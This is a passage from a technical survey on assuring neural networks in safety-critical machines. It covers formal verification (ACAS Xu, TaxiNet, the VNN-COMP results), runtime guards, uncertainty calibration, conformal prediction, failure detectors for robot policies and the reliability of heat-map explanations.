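$$y \le \left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1\right)+\left(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\right) = x_1+2 \le 3$$

This bound is better than 4 but slightly too loose to show that y is below 3. The tool can split the problem at x₂ = 0 and fit tighter lines in each half, which lowers the bound to about 2.67 and proves the claim with two cases instead of four. On larger networks, the tool keeps splitting wherever its bounds are too loose.

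### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test of verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table, which together take up under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory in an encounter they did not simulate.

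Katz and Barrett's team built Reluplex, a tool that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU rules, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

Reluplex checked ten properties, one of which was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Some properties applied to one network and others to dozens, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in 5. One proof about a single network took 50 hours.

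Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks violated it because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The developers decided that this was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The remaining refutation exposed a real fault in one network, which could produce an unexpected turn advisory where the original table would not. Its developers planned to retrain it.

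These proofs concern single advisories. They do not show that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left that question to future work. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed, with safeguards that make errors unlikely but not impossible.

### What current tools can prove

Verification has become much faster since then. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), compares 13 tools on 3,618 queries. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them,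 PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and case splitting, as in the small example. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (13,000 weights each) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
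| VGG16 image classifier (138 million weights) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers (up to 76,000 weights) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers (up to 1.8 million weights) | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 queries cover only whether small changes to an image, in some cases to a single pixel, can alter its label. The vision transformers tested are much smaller than VGG16 but contain operations that are hard to approximate with straight lines. The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for automated driving, because the tool found many small image changes that cause a sign to be misclassified and proved none of the networks safe against such changes on any test image.

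Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 84% of a standard set of small images correctly, and a tool could prove that 66% would still be classified correctly after any change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%.

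A proof's reliability also depends on the tool that produced it. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported a proof for all 200 queries, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty tools. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other networks. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up received none in the main track, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

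### No formula for a pedestrian

For ACAS Xu, engineers could write the input set X as five ranges. For a pedestrian detector, X should contain every image that shows a pedestrian, but no formula defines that set of pixel arrays. Anyone who had such a formula could program the detector directly and would hardly need to train it. Faster proof tools do not help, because engineers cannot write down the statement they want to prove.

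Most proofs about image networks therefore concern local robustness. The engineer takes an image x that a person has labelled and proves that the network gives the same label to every image x′ in which no pixel differs by more than ε:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

For the vision transformers in the competition, ε was one brightness step out of 255. Fog changes an image far more than that. The lightest fog from *FogDrive* preserves 49% of the contrast at 40 metres. If a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fog has a brightness of 0.8, the coat's brightness in the image rises to 0.51 at that distance, a change of 78 steps.

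Raising ε to 78 would make the requirement wrong. If every pixel can change by that much, the set includes images in which the coat is as bright as the wall behind it. The pedestrian is invisible in those images, so a correct detector should not report one.

A better approach is to describe one kind of change with a formula. The competition included classifiers for indoor robots, with queries about what happens when the camera moves or turns slightly. The winner proved 93 of these 100 queries, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Engineers could treat fog similarly by computing the foggy image from a clear one and proving that the network detects the pedestrian at every density up to some limit. This would improve on testing three densities, but it would cover only one pedestrian in one scene, and only fog that behaves as the formula assumes. To make a claim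 about pedestrians in general, engineers would have to repeat the proof for a representative sample of scenes, and they would again need statistics to generalize from that sample.

### What a proof about a taxiing aircraft assumes

TaxiNet, a research system that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing, shows how much can be proved about a network that takes images as input. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the runway's centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Each steering command affects the next image, so small errors can build up, and local robustness is not enough. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for sequences of image disturbances that would make the system fail, and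 found some that steer the aircraft off the runway.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) presents a closed-loop proof for the same controller, meaning one that covers the whole cycle of image, steering and movement. Its main idea is to replace the missing formula for runway images with a second network.

1. They trained an image generator that takes p, θ and two further numbers, which stand for other variation such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Its output is a runway image.
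2. They fed this image straight into TaxiNet's network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so X is simply four ranges.
3. They divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verification tool to bound the steering angle in each cell.
4. From the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

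The result guarantees that an aircraft starting anywhere on the 20-metre-wide runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the proof feasible, including shrinking colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 greyscale and replacing the original generator with a smaller imitation. The team also excluded extreme values of the two extra inputs, because the generator often produced flawed images there. The equations of motion add further assumptions, such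 as a constant speed of 5 metres per second and wheels that do not slip.

To check the generator, the researchers measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. Even the worst match differed only slightly, in the angle of the runway's edge. This is good evidence that the generator covers the simulated stretch of runway, but the evidence does not extend to fog or a dirty lens, because the training images contain neither.

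The proof is consistent with the failures that Julian's team found, because it does not cover images outside the generator's range. In the 2026 competition, nine tools settled all 60 queries about the combined generator and steering network, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle in this case. It is still unknown whether a real camera would deliver only images that the generator can produce.

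### Proving a guard instead of the network

Instead of proving properties of the network, engineers can build a simple guard that overrides it, an approach called runtime assurance. A car's braking guard shows why this is attractive. The car in the foggy street needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Suppose its guard measures the gap to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, with an error of at most 1 metre, and brakes whenever the measured gap is below 25.5 metres.

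If the measured gap is at least 25.5 metres, the true gap is at least 24.5. The car travels at most 1.4 metres before the next measurement, so at least 23.1 metres remain, which is enough to stop. The car therefore never hits a stationary obstacle, as long as it starts with enough room and stays at or below 50 km/h. The argument holds for every command the planner could give, so the planner can be a network of any size, and nobody needs to understand how it works.

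Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour such guards, call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers seek assurance for the component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. They see a spectrum between the two, based on how much the safety argument relies on the learned component.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) applies a runtime assurance standard, ASTM F3269, to a camera-based taxiing system much like TaxiNet. The standard calls for a conventional monitor, a switch and a fallback that engineers can fully assure. The paper's design adds a second network. In simulation, the first network steered more accurately overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the second was less sensitive to dirt. The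 monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of those places, and to the fallback when neither network is good enough.

In another example, the monitor changes networks only after the image has been blurred for ten seconds. The wait prevents rapid switching, but an aircraft moving at TaxiNet's speed covers 50 metres in that time. The switching rules come from simulated runs, so they reflect only the conditions someone chose to vary. A monitor could instead score how unfamiliar each image is, if experiments show that such scores are reliable.

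### What the guard has to know

The braking proof assumes that the measured gap is correct to within a metre. If fog hides a pedestrian from the sensor, the guard measures the distance to whatever stands behind them and does not brake. If the guard uses the planner's own object list, one missed detection makes both the guard and the planner fail. The proof also needs an assumption about how people move, because no guard can stop the car in time for someone who steps out 15 metres ahead.

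Supporters of guards can answer that a guard needs less information than the component it watches. The planner has to identify an object and work out where it is going, while the guard only has to detect whether something solid is within about 25 metres. Radar can often do this in fog. But radar also produces ghost objects, because it picks up echoes from harmless metal such as plates in the road. To ignore those echoes, the guard has to distinguish them from obstacles, which is again a perception problem. A taxiing aircraft is an easier case, because a guard could use a satellite receiver and a map of the runway, rather than a camera, to detect that the aircraft is nearing the edge.

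When a guard needs learned perception, Bloomfield and Rushby propose reducing the trust placed in it by using different kinds of perception in parallel, defining narrow operating conditions, and giving any guard that relies on learning a simpler guard of its own. The chain of guards should end in conventional components. This limits the damage from any one mistake, but the layers add little protection if they all fail to detect the same pedestrian.

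Rueß and Burton object that removing the learned component from the safety-critical path works for only a rather small class of systems. The fallback can also be unsafe or unavailable. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet taxiway, but it is more dangerous on a motorway and impossible for an aeroplane in flight.

Guards therefore protect much better against bad decisions than against missing information. If a planner has reliable sensors, a guard that has been proved correct is probably the better choice, because nobody has to verify the planner. In perception, engineers must assure some learned component directly unless a simpler sensor can supply the one fact the guard needs.

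### Systems with foundation models

Developers now also build machines around foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data. Some of these models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda for making such systems safe and argues that verifying the models directly faces severe problems of scale and specification.

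They propose that the foundation model should help build a symbolic world model rather than control the machine directly. The world model is an explicit record of objects, their positions and their relations, like a richer version of the car's object list. Separate software then reasons about this record and plans from it. Engineers can verify parts of that software, and a monitor, a switch and a verified safe controller back up the whole system.

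Each connection between components would have a written contract stating what a component assumes and what its output should satisfy. A contract for perception might assume at most light fog and require pedestrian positions to be accurate to within a metre. When the assumptions fail, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess. Foundation models could help draft these contracts and generate test scenarios, provided that engineers check the results independently.

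The contracts would state the braking guard's hidden premise, so that testers know exactly what to measure. The premise could still be false, because the world model comes from learned perception, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and distribution shift carry over into it. They also note that information can get lost at each boundary between components, which may reduce the performance that makes foundation models attractive.

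A perception contract will usually have to be statistical, because nobody can prove it for all images. Suppose tests show that positions are accurate within a metre in 99.9% of frames. At ten frames a second, the contract fails once every 100 seconds on average. Engineers can build a guard that tolerates single bad frames, but fifteen in a row would amount to the 1.5-second delay that led to the collision in the foggy street. The average failure rate does not show how often such runs occur.

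## Experiments on whether a learned component knows when it is unsure

A perception component can report "unknown" instead of a guess only if engineers can tell when its guesses are likely to be wrong. Most components already output a number that seems to indicate this, such as the score of 0.3 for the pedestrian in the fog. Researchers have spent about a decade testing how reliable these numbers are, at first mostly on photographs and more recently on road scenes and robots.

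### Where confidence scores come from

A network that classifies an image first computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number T, called the temperature, is 1 during training. If the raw scores for "pedestrian", "signpost" and "background" are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula does not ensure that two-thirds of the objects scoring 0.67 for "pedestrian" are pedestrians, even though these outputs look like probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains why training tends to make the top score too high. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, training keeps raising the top scores because greater confidence can still reduce the error measure.

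An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that began training with different random weights. Engineers treat disagreement among the networks as a sign that they lack knowledge. If five networks score a shape in fog at 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for "pedestrian", the ensemble reports 0.46, while a single network might report 0.9 or 0.1. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

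Bayesian methods treat the weights themselves as uncertain. Ideally, one would average the predictions of every possible setting of the weights θ, giving more influence to settings that the training data D make more probable:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral for millions of weights, so engineers approximate it. Variational inference replaces the true distribution over the weights with a simple one, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and draws samples from it. Monte Carlo dropout runs the image through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. All of these methods add computing time. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation per image as one network, which matters in a car that has to process several images a second.

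### Comparing confidence with outcomes

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure calibration, testers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

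Here n is the total number of predictions, n_m the number in bin m, acc_m the share of those that are correct, and conf_m their average confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.60 and half are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%.

Scores can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If 30% of image patches contain a pedestrian, a detector that outputs 0.3 for every patch is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help the planner distinguish patches with a pedestrian from those without. Researchers therefore also measure how well scores rank failures above successes. A common measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. It is 50% for random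 scores and 100% for a perfect ranking.

Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of 2017 were overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much smaller and older design. To reduce the error, they used temperature scaling. They left the weights unchanged and chose the value of T that best matched confidence to outcomes on 5,000 images kept out of training. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would change the scores to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does too. The large network's calibration error fell to 1.3%. But the method assumes that the images used to set T come from the same distribution as the images the network later classifies.

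### Calibration after the conditions change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained and tuned each method on clean photographs, then ran it on 80 distorted versions of the test set, made by applying 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table shows the calibration error that each method exceeded on a quarter of those versions.

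| Method | Small photographs, 10 classes | Large photographs, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 28.8% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 18.0% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 17.4% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 11.0% | 5.3% |

Confidence became less reliable as the distortion grew, with every method tested. Temperature scaling corrects a fixed amount of overconfidence, but the overconfidence grows with the distortion. On ad-click data, it raised the median calibration error from 9.7% to 11.3%. Ensembles did best overall. Their size alone does not explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Ensembles of five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Variational inference did very well on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems.

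Even the 5.3% calibration error is less reassuring than it looks, because the measure treats overconfidence and excessive caution alike and averages over all images in a test set. A detector could be well calibrated on average but overconfident about the few pedestrians it is most likely to miss.

### Performance in each driving situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on 10,000 road images labelled by weather and time of day. Overall, the detector found 65% of the people in the images.

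| Situation | People in the images | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The overall figure is a poor guide to fog at dawn, even though it looks very precise because it rests on so many people. CUBICS keeps a separate record for each situation and estimates the success rate as (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of successes in n cases. This gives 25% for fog at dawn or dusk. With only 22 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 44%, and perhaps outside that range if several of the 22 people appear in the same image.

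When it is uncertain which situation the car is in, the method can divide evidence between records. If the probability of fog is 80% and the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a miss to the foggy record and 0.2 to the clear one. To get an overall estimate, it weights each situation by how often it occurs. In the test, this gave the same 65% as simple pooling, but with 21 times as much uncertainty, because the calculation retained the uncertainty about rare situations.

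This approach uses recorded results rather than the network's own confidence scores, so an engineer can decide to restrict driving in fog at dawn even if the scores there are high. It depends on correct weather labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose. They also acknowledge that every added condition multiplies the number of situations, and that their counts treat a missed person nearby the same as one far away and mostly hidden.

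### Deriving a 90% guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to attach a guaranteed error rate to new predictions, such as a network's estimates of the distance to a pedestrian.

1. Engineers collect 99 cases that they did not use for training and measure the network's error in each.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which might be 4 metres.
3. For each new image, they report the network's estimate plus or minus 4 metres.

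To see why this gives 90% coverage, add the error on the new image to the 99 earlier ones. If all 100 cases come from the same conditions in random order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most 4 metres if its rank is 90 or below, and the probability of that is 90%. In general, for n calibration cases and a tolerated error rate α, engineers take the error with rank

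$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument requires no understanding of the network and no assumption that it is any good. A poor network simply gets wider intervals. This version, which keeps the calibration cases apart from the training data, is called split conformal prediction.

A low target error rate requires many cases because k cannot exceed n. A 10% target needs at least 9 cases, but a target of one in a million needs 999,999, so the method still requires large samples when failures are rare. Some robot studies use little data. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its warning threshold at the highest score among just 19 successful runs, which is meant to limit false alarms to 5% of such runs.

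The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With a single set of 99 cases, the true coverage is typically between 87% and 93%. With 19 runs and a 5% target, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

### How fog can break the guarantee

The guarantee averages over conditions as well. Suppose fog makes up 5% of scenes, the intervals contain the true distance in only 40% of foggy scenes, and overall coverage is exactly 90%. Coverage in the other scenes, c, must then be about 93%:

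$$0.05\times 0.40+0.95\,c=0.90\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c\approx 0.926$$

If the car moves to a place where half of all scenes are foggy, overall coverage becomes

$$0.50\times 0.40+0.50\times 0.926\approx 0.66$$

The error rate has risen from 10% to 34%, although the network and its performance in fog have not changed. Even where the guarantee held, it was of little use to a pedestrian in fog, for whom the interval was wrong 60% of the time.

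Engineers can calibrate separately for fog. Zheng and colleagues point to work of this kind, in which error bounds vary with the system's state, as a way to write contracts for perception. But engineers need enough foggy examples and a reliable way to recognise fog. The 22 people in the CUBICS data for fog at dawn or dusk would be enough for a 10% target, but a 1% target needs at least 99. Separate calibration also works only for conditions that someone has thought to list.

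### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers try to catch conditions that nobody listed in advance by detecting inputs unlike the training data. One common method uses the network's internal features, the numbers its intermediate layers compute from an image. The detector measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Other detectors use low confidence or disagreement within an ensemble. Low confidence alone is a weak signal. When Ovadia and colleagues showed non-digit images to networks trained on digits, most of the methods they tested still produced confident answers.

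Lowering the distance threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms. How good the trade-off can be depends on how much the familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. If p and q are their probability distributions, every possible detector satisfies

$$\text{miss rate}+\text{false-alarm rate}\;\ge\;\sum_x \min\bigl(p(x),q(x)\bigr)$$

If the overlap on the right is 70%, a detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar images must raise false alarms on at least 60% of the familiar ones. A larger network cannot lower this minimum, but another sensor can, by adding information that the image lacks. The bound fits the earlier finding that a detector for street scenes did badly on light fog, which changes the images only slightly.

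The training data also contain no examples of unfamiliar inputs. A useful detector has to accept most familiar images, and it will also accept other images that are similar by its measure. The familiar data cannot rule out that a future hazard will be among these. Developers therefore cannot guarantee that a detector will catch every kind of unfamiliar input unless they assume something about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones.

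A robot may also succeed in an unfamiliar situation, such as when it gets a new instruction. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for robots, argues that treating every new situation as a failure is too restrictive for machines that people expect to handle new tasks.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a hazard that the car's perception would miss. A detector raises an alarm in 95% of those scenes and in 1% of harmless ones. That sounds impressive, but a million scenes contain only 100 such hazards, so the detector raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any hazard rate π:

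$$P(\text{hazard}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi\cdot \text{detection rate}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be true. Raising the detector's threshold enough to achieve this would probably make it miss many more hazards.

The value of such a detector depends on what the car does after an alarm. Braking hard for 10,000 false alarms to respond to 95 hazards could easily cause more injuries than it prevents. Slowing down a little might be acceptable. Handing each alarm to a remote operator is risky, because someone who finds one real problem in a hundred alarms may stop looking carefully.

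### Robots that ask for help

In 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Their method, KnowNo, works with robots that plan using a language model. For example, a person might ask the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using earlier tasks so that the right action stays on the list at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks for help if several do.

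This method suits ambiguous instructions, which a person can clarify with a short answer. It does not detect that the gripper is about to drop the bowl, and its guarantee again depends on new tasks resembling the earlier ones.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

Vision-language-action models, the foundation models that control a robot's movements directly, do not produce a list of options for a person to choose from. Researchers instead attach separate detectors that warn when a run is going wrong. These warnings are most valuable on unfamiliar tasks, where the models fail more often.

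*SAFE* uses a small network with one or two layers to compute a failure score at every step from a large model's internal features. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs, then tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. They also tried to predict failure from the probabilities that the large model assigns to its own outputs. With OpenVLA as the large model, the best of these confidence measures had an ROC-AUC of 54%, barely better than chance, while the small network reached 72–73%. With π₀-FAST, the figures were 69% and 80–84%. The internal features evidently contained information about failure that the confidence measures did not capture.

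*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs, which limits how often the detector interrupts a run that would have succeeded. This guarantee does not limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) offers the same kind of guarantee.

Robot failure alarms, like Tesla's warnings about poor visibility, also have to come in time. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count an alarm as a success only if it comes by the time the failure becomes apparent, a moment that an AI model labelled from video. When training their detector, VLA-TuG, they used only the part of each failed run before that moment, so that it would learn the signs that precede a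 failure.

They compared three ways of setting the threshold, each with a 20% limit on false alarms, in 14 trials on 218 simulated tasks. Each trial held back some tasks as new, but some trials held back the same tasks, so the 14 trials cover only ten different sets of new tasks. The maximum-score rule applies conformal prediction to the highest score in each successful run. The time-varying rule lets the threshold change during the run, as *SAFE* does. The joint test accepts a threshold only if the calibration runs give 90% confidence that it both keeps false alarms to at most 20% and catches at least 35% of failures in time.

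| Threshold rule | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 19% | 37% | 73% | 62% |
| Time-varying | 18% | 31% | 54% | 47% |
| Joint test (7 of 14 trials) | 10% | 16% | 58% | 37% |

On familiar tasks, the maximum-score rule's false-alarm rate met the limit on average but exceeded it in 6 of the 14 trials, which is expected because the guarantee covers only the average. On new tasks, the rate was nearly twice the limit. Thresholds that engineers set in familiar conditions still fail in new ones, seven years after the tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

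The joint test did better on new tasks, staying within the false-alarm limit in five of the seven trials where it accepted a threshold, though it caught only 37% of failures in time. It accepted no threshold in the other seven trials. This is useful because engineers learn before deployment that the detector cannot support the claim they want to make. It also means that the averages for the joint test may come from easier cases than the other averages.

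An alarm at the moment of failure counts as in time, so these figures do not guarantee any lead time for a person or a backup controller. When the researchers moved the labelled moment of failure two seconds later, VLA-TuG's detection score on new simulated tasks improved by only about 2 points, which suggests that few of its alarms come just after the failure. VLA-TuG computes its score in about a tenth of a millisecond, which is negligible for a robot that chooses new movements every 120 to 400 milliseconds. In two demonstrations, the researchers paused the robot after an alarm and nudged its arm towards the right place, and the task then succeeded, but they did not measure how often this works.

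The detector performed much worse on a real robot arm. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. Random alarms at the start of runs would score 20% on this measure, while VLA-TuG scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones. The real-robot data are noisy, with only 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration, but they give little reason to rely on the detector for a new task.

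The robots in these experiments also fail far more often than any acceptable product would. In the simulated tasks, 58% of runs failed. At that rate, the joint test's two targets imply that at least 71% of alarms are true. For a robot that fails in 1% of runs, the same targets would guarantee only that at least 1.7% of alarms are true.

### Warnings that depend on the same network

Most of these methods rely on the network whose errors they are supposed to reveal. If a network responds to a person under an umbrella exactly as it responds to a bush, its confidence and internal features will be the same for both, so a detector that uses only those numbers cannot tell the person from the bush.

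*SAFE* shows that this objection does not apply to every error, since features can contain signs of failure that do not appear in the output. Where it does apply, engineers need information from another source.

A separate sensor is the most direct source of warning that a network may be wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network is unsure, but that does not help if the network is confidently wrong. Comparing the sensors all the time and treating disagreement as a warning is safer. The case for constant comparison rests mainly on physics, such as radar's ability to penetrate fog. The robot experiments do not test it, because VLA-TuG uses features that the robot's own model computed from its usual cameras. Each extra sensor also adds its own false alarms, such as when radar detects objects that aren't there.

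Engineers can also train the detector on separate data, with labels that record whether each run succeeded. This gives the detector information that the original model never had, but the benefit shrinks when conditions change. Podolinsky and colleagues tested detectors on whole skills that were missing from the training data, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. On their average measure, VLA-TuG fell from 68% on familiar tasks to 39% on new skills. A detector based on distance between features fell from 71% to 16%, which is worse than random alarms. *SAFECAST* (2026) explores training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered scenes as a possible remedy. Like the situation records in CUBICS, this depends on people choosing the right conditions.

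The remaining option is a more cautious threshold. When Podolinsky and colleagues raised the false-alarm limit to 50%, the maximum-score rule caught 90% of failures on new tasks in time, but it also interrupted 79% of the runs that would have succeeded. That interruption rate may be tolerable for a laboratory robot arm, which can pause until someone checks it, but not for a car, which cannot stop in four out of five ordinary scenes.

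## Experiments on explaining what a learned component does

A failure alarm gives engineers a reason to examine a component but does not identify the cause. Researchers have several techniques for finding causes and have recently begun to test them on the networks that control cars and robots.

Suppose an automated car brakes at a crossing where a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb and the car in front has its brake lights on. A network that reacted to the pedestrian will probably also brake for pedestrians when no other car is there, but one that reacted only to the car in front may hit them. Both networks brake in this scene, so engineers need a faithful explanation, one that identifies what caused the braking.

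### Heat maps over the image

A heat map highlights the pixels that had the most influence on an output. The simplest method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly:

$$H_i=\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here s is the network's braking score and x_i is the brightness of pixel i. If the highlighted pixels outline the pedestrian, that suggests but does not prove that the car braked for the pedestrian.

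Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that reflects its learning should change. Maps made from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method known for its sharp pictures, barely did. The guided backpropagation maps mostly outlined objects, much as a simple edge detector would. An engineer could easily mistake such an outline of a pedestrian for evidence that the network had recognised one.

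A method can pass this test and still mislead. Suppose the braking score is

$$s=\min(1,\;p+c)$$

where p is the evidence for a pedestrian and c the evidence for a braking car ahead, and both equal 1. A slight change in either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. The heat map is blank even though these two objects are the only causes of the braking.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) uses heat maps as supporting evidence in a study of two driving planners and describes several ways the maps can mislead. Part of a network may respond to lighting or weather, which have no single location in the image, or to the car's own speed, which is not in the image at all. In a planner called GTRS, the network's construction produced strong heat in the centre of the image, where a car ahead usually appears, regardless of what the image showed.

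### Changing the scene

A more direct test is to edit the scene and run the network again. If the car no longer brakes after engineers erase the pedestrian, the pedestrian was necessary for the braking. But in the example above, the score stays at 1 when engineers erase either the pedestrian or the other car, and drops only when they erase both. Testing every combination of three objects requires eight versions of the scene, and ten objects require 1,024.

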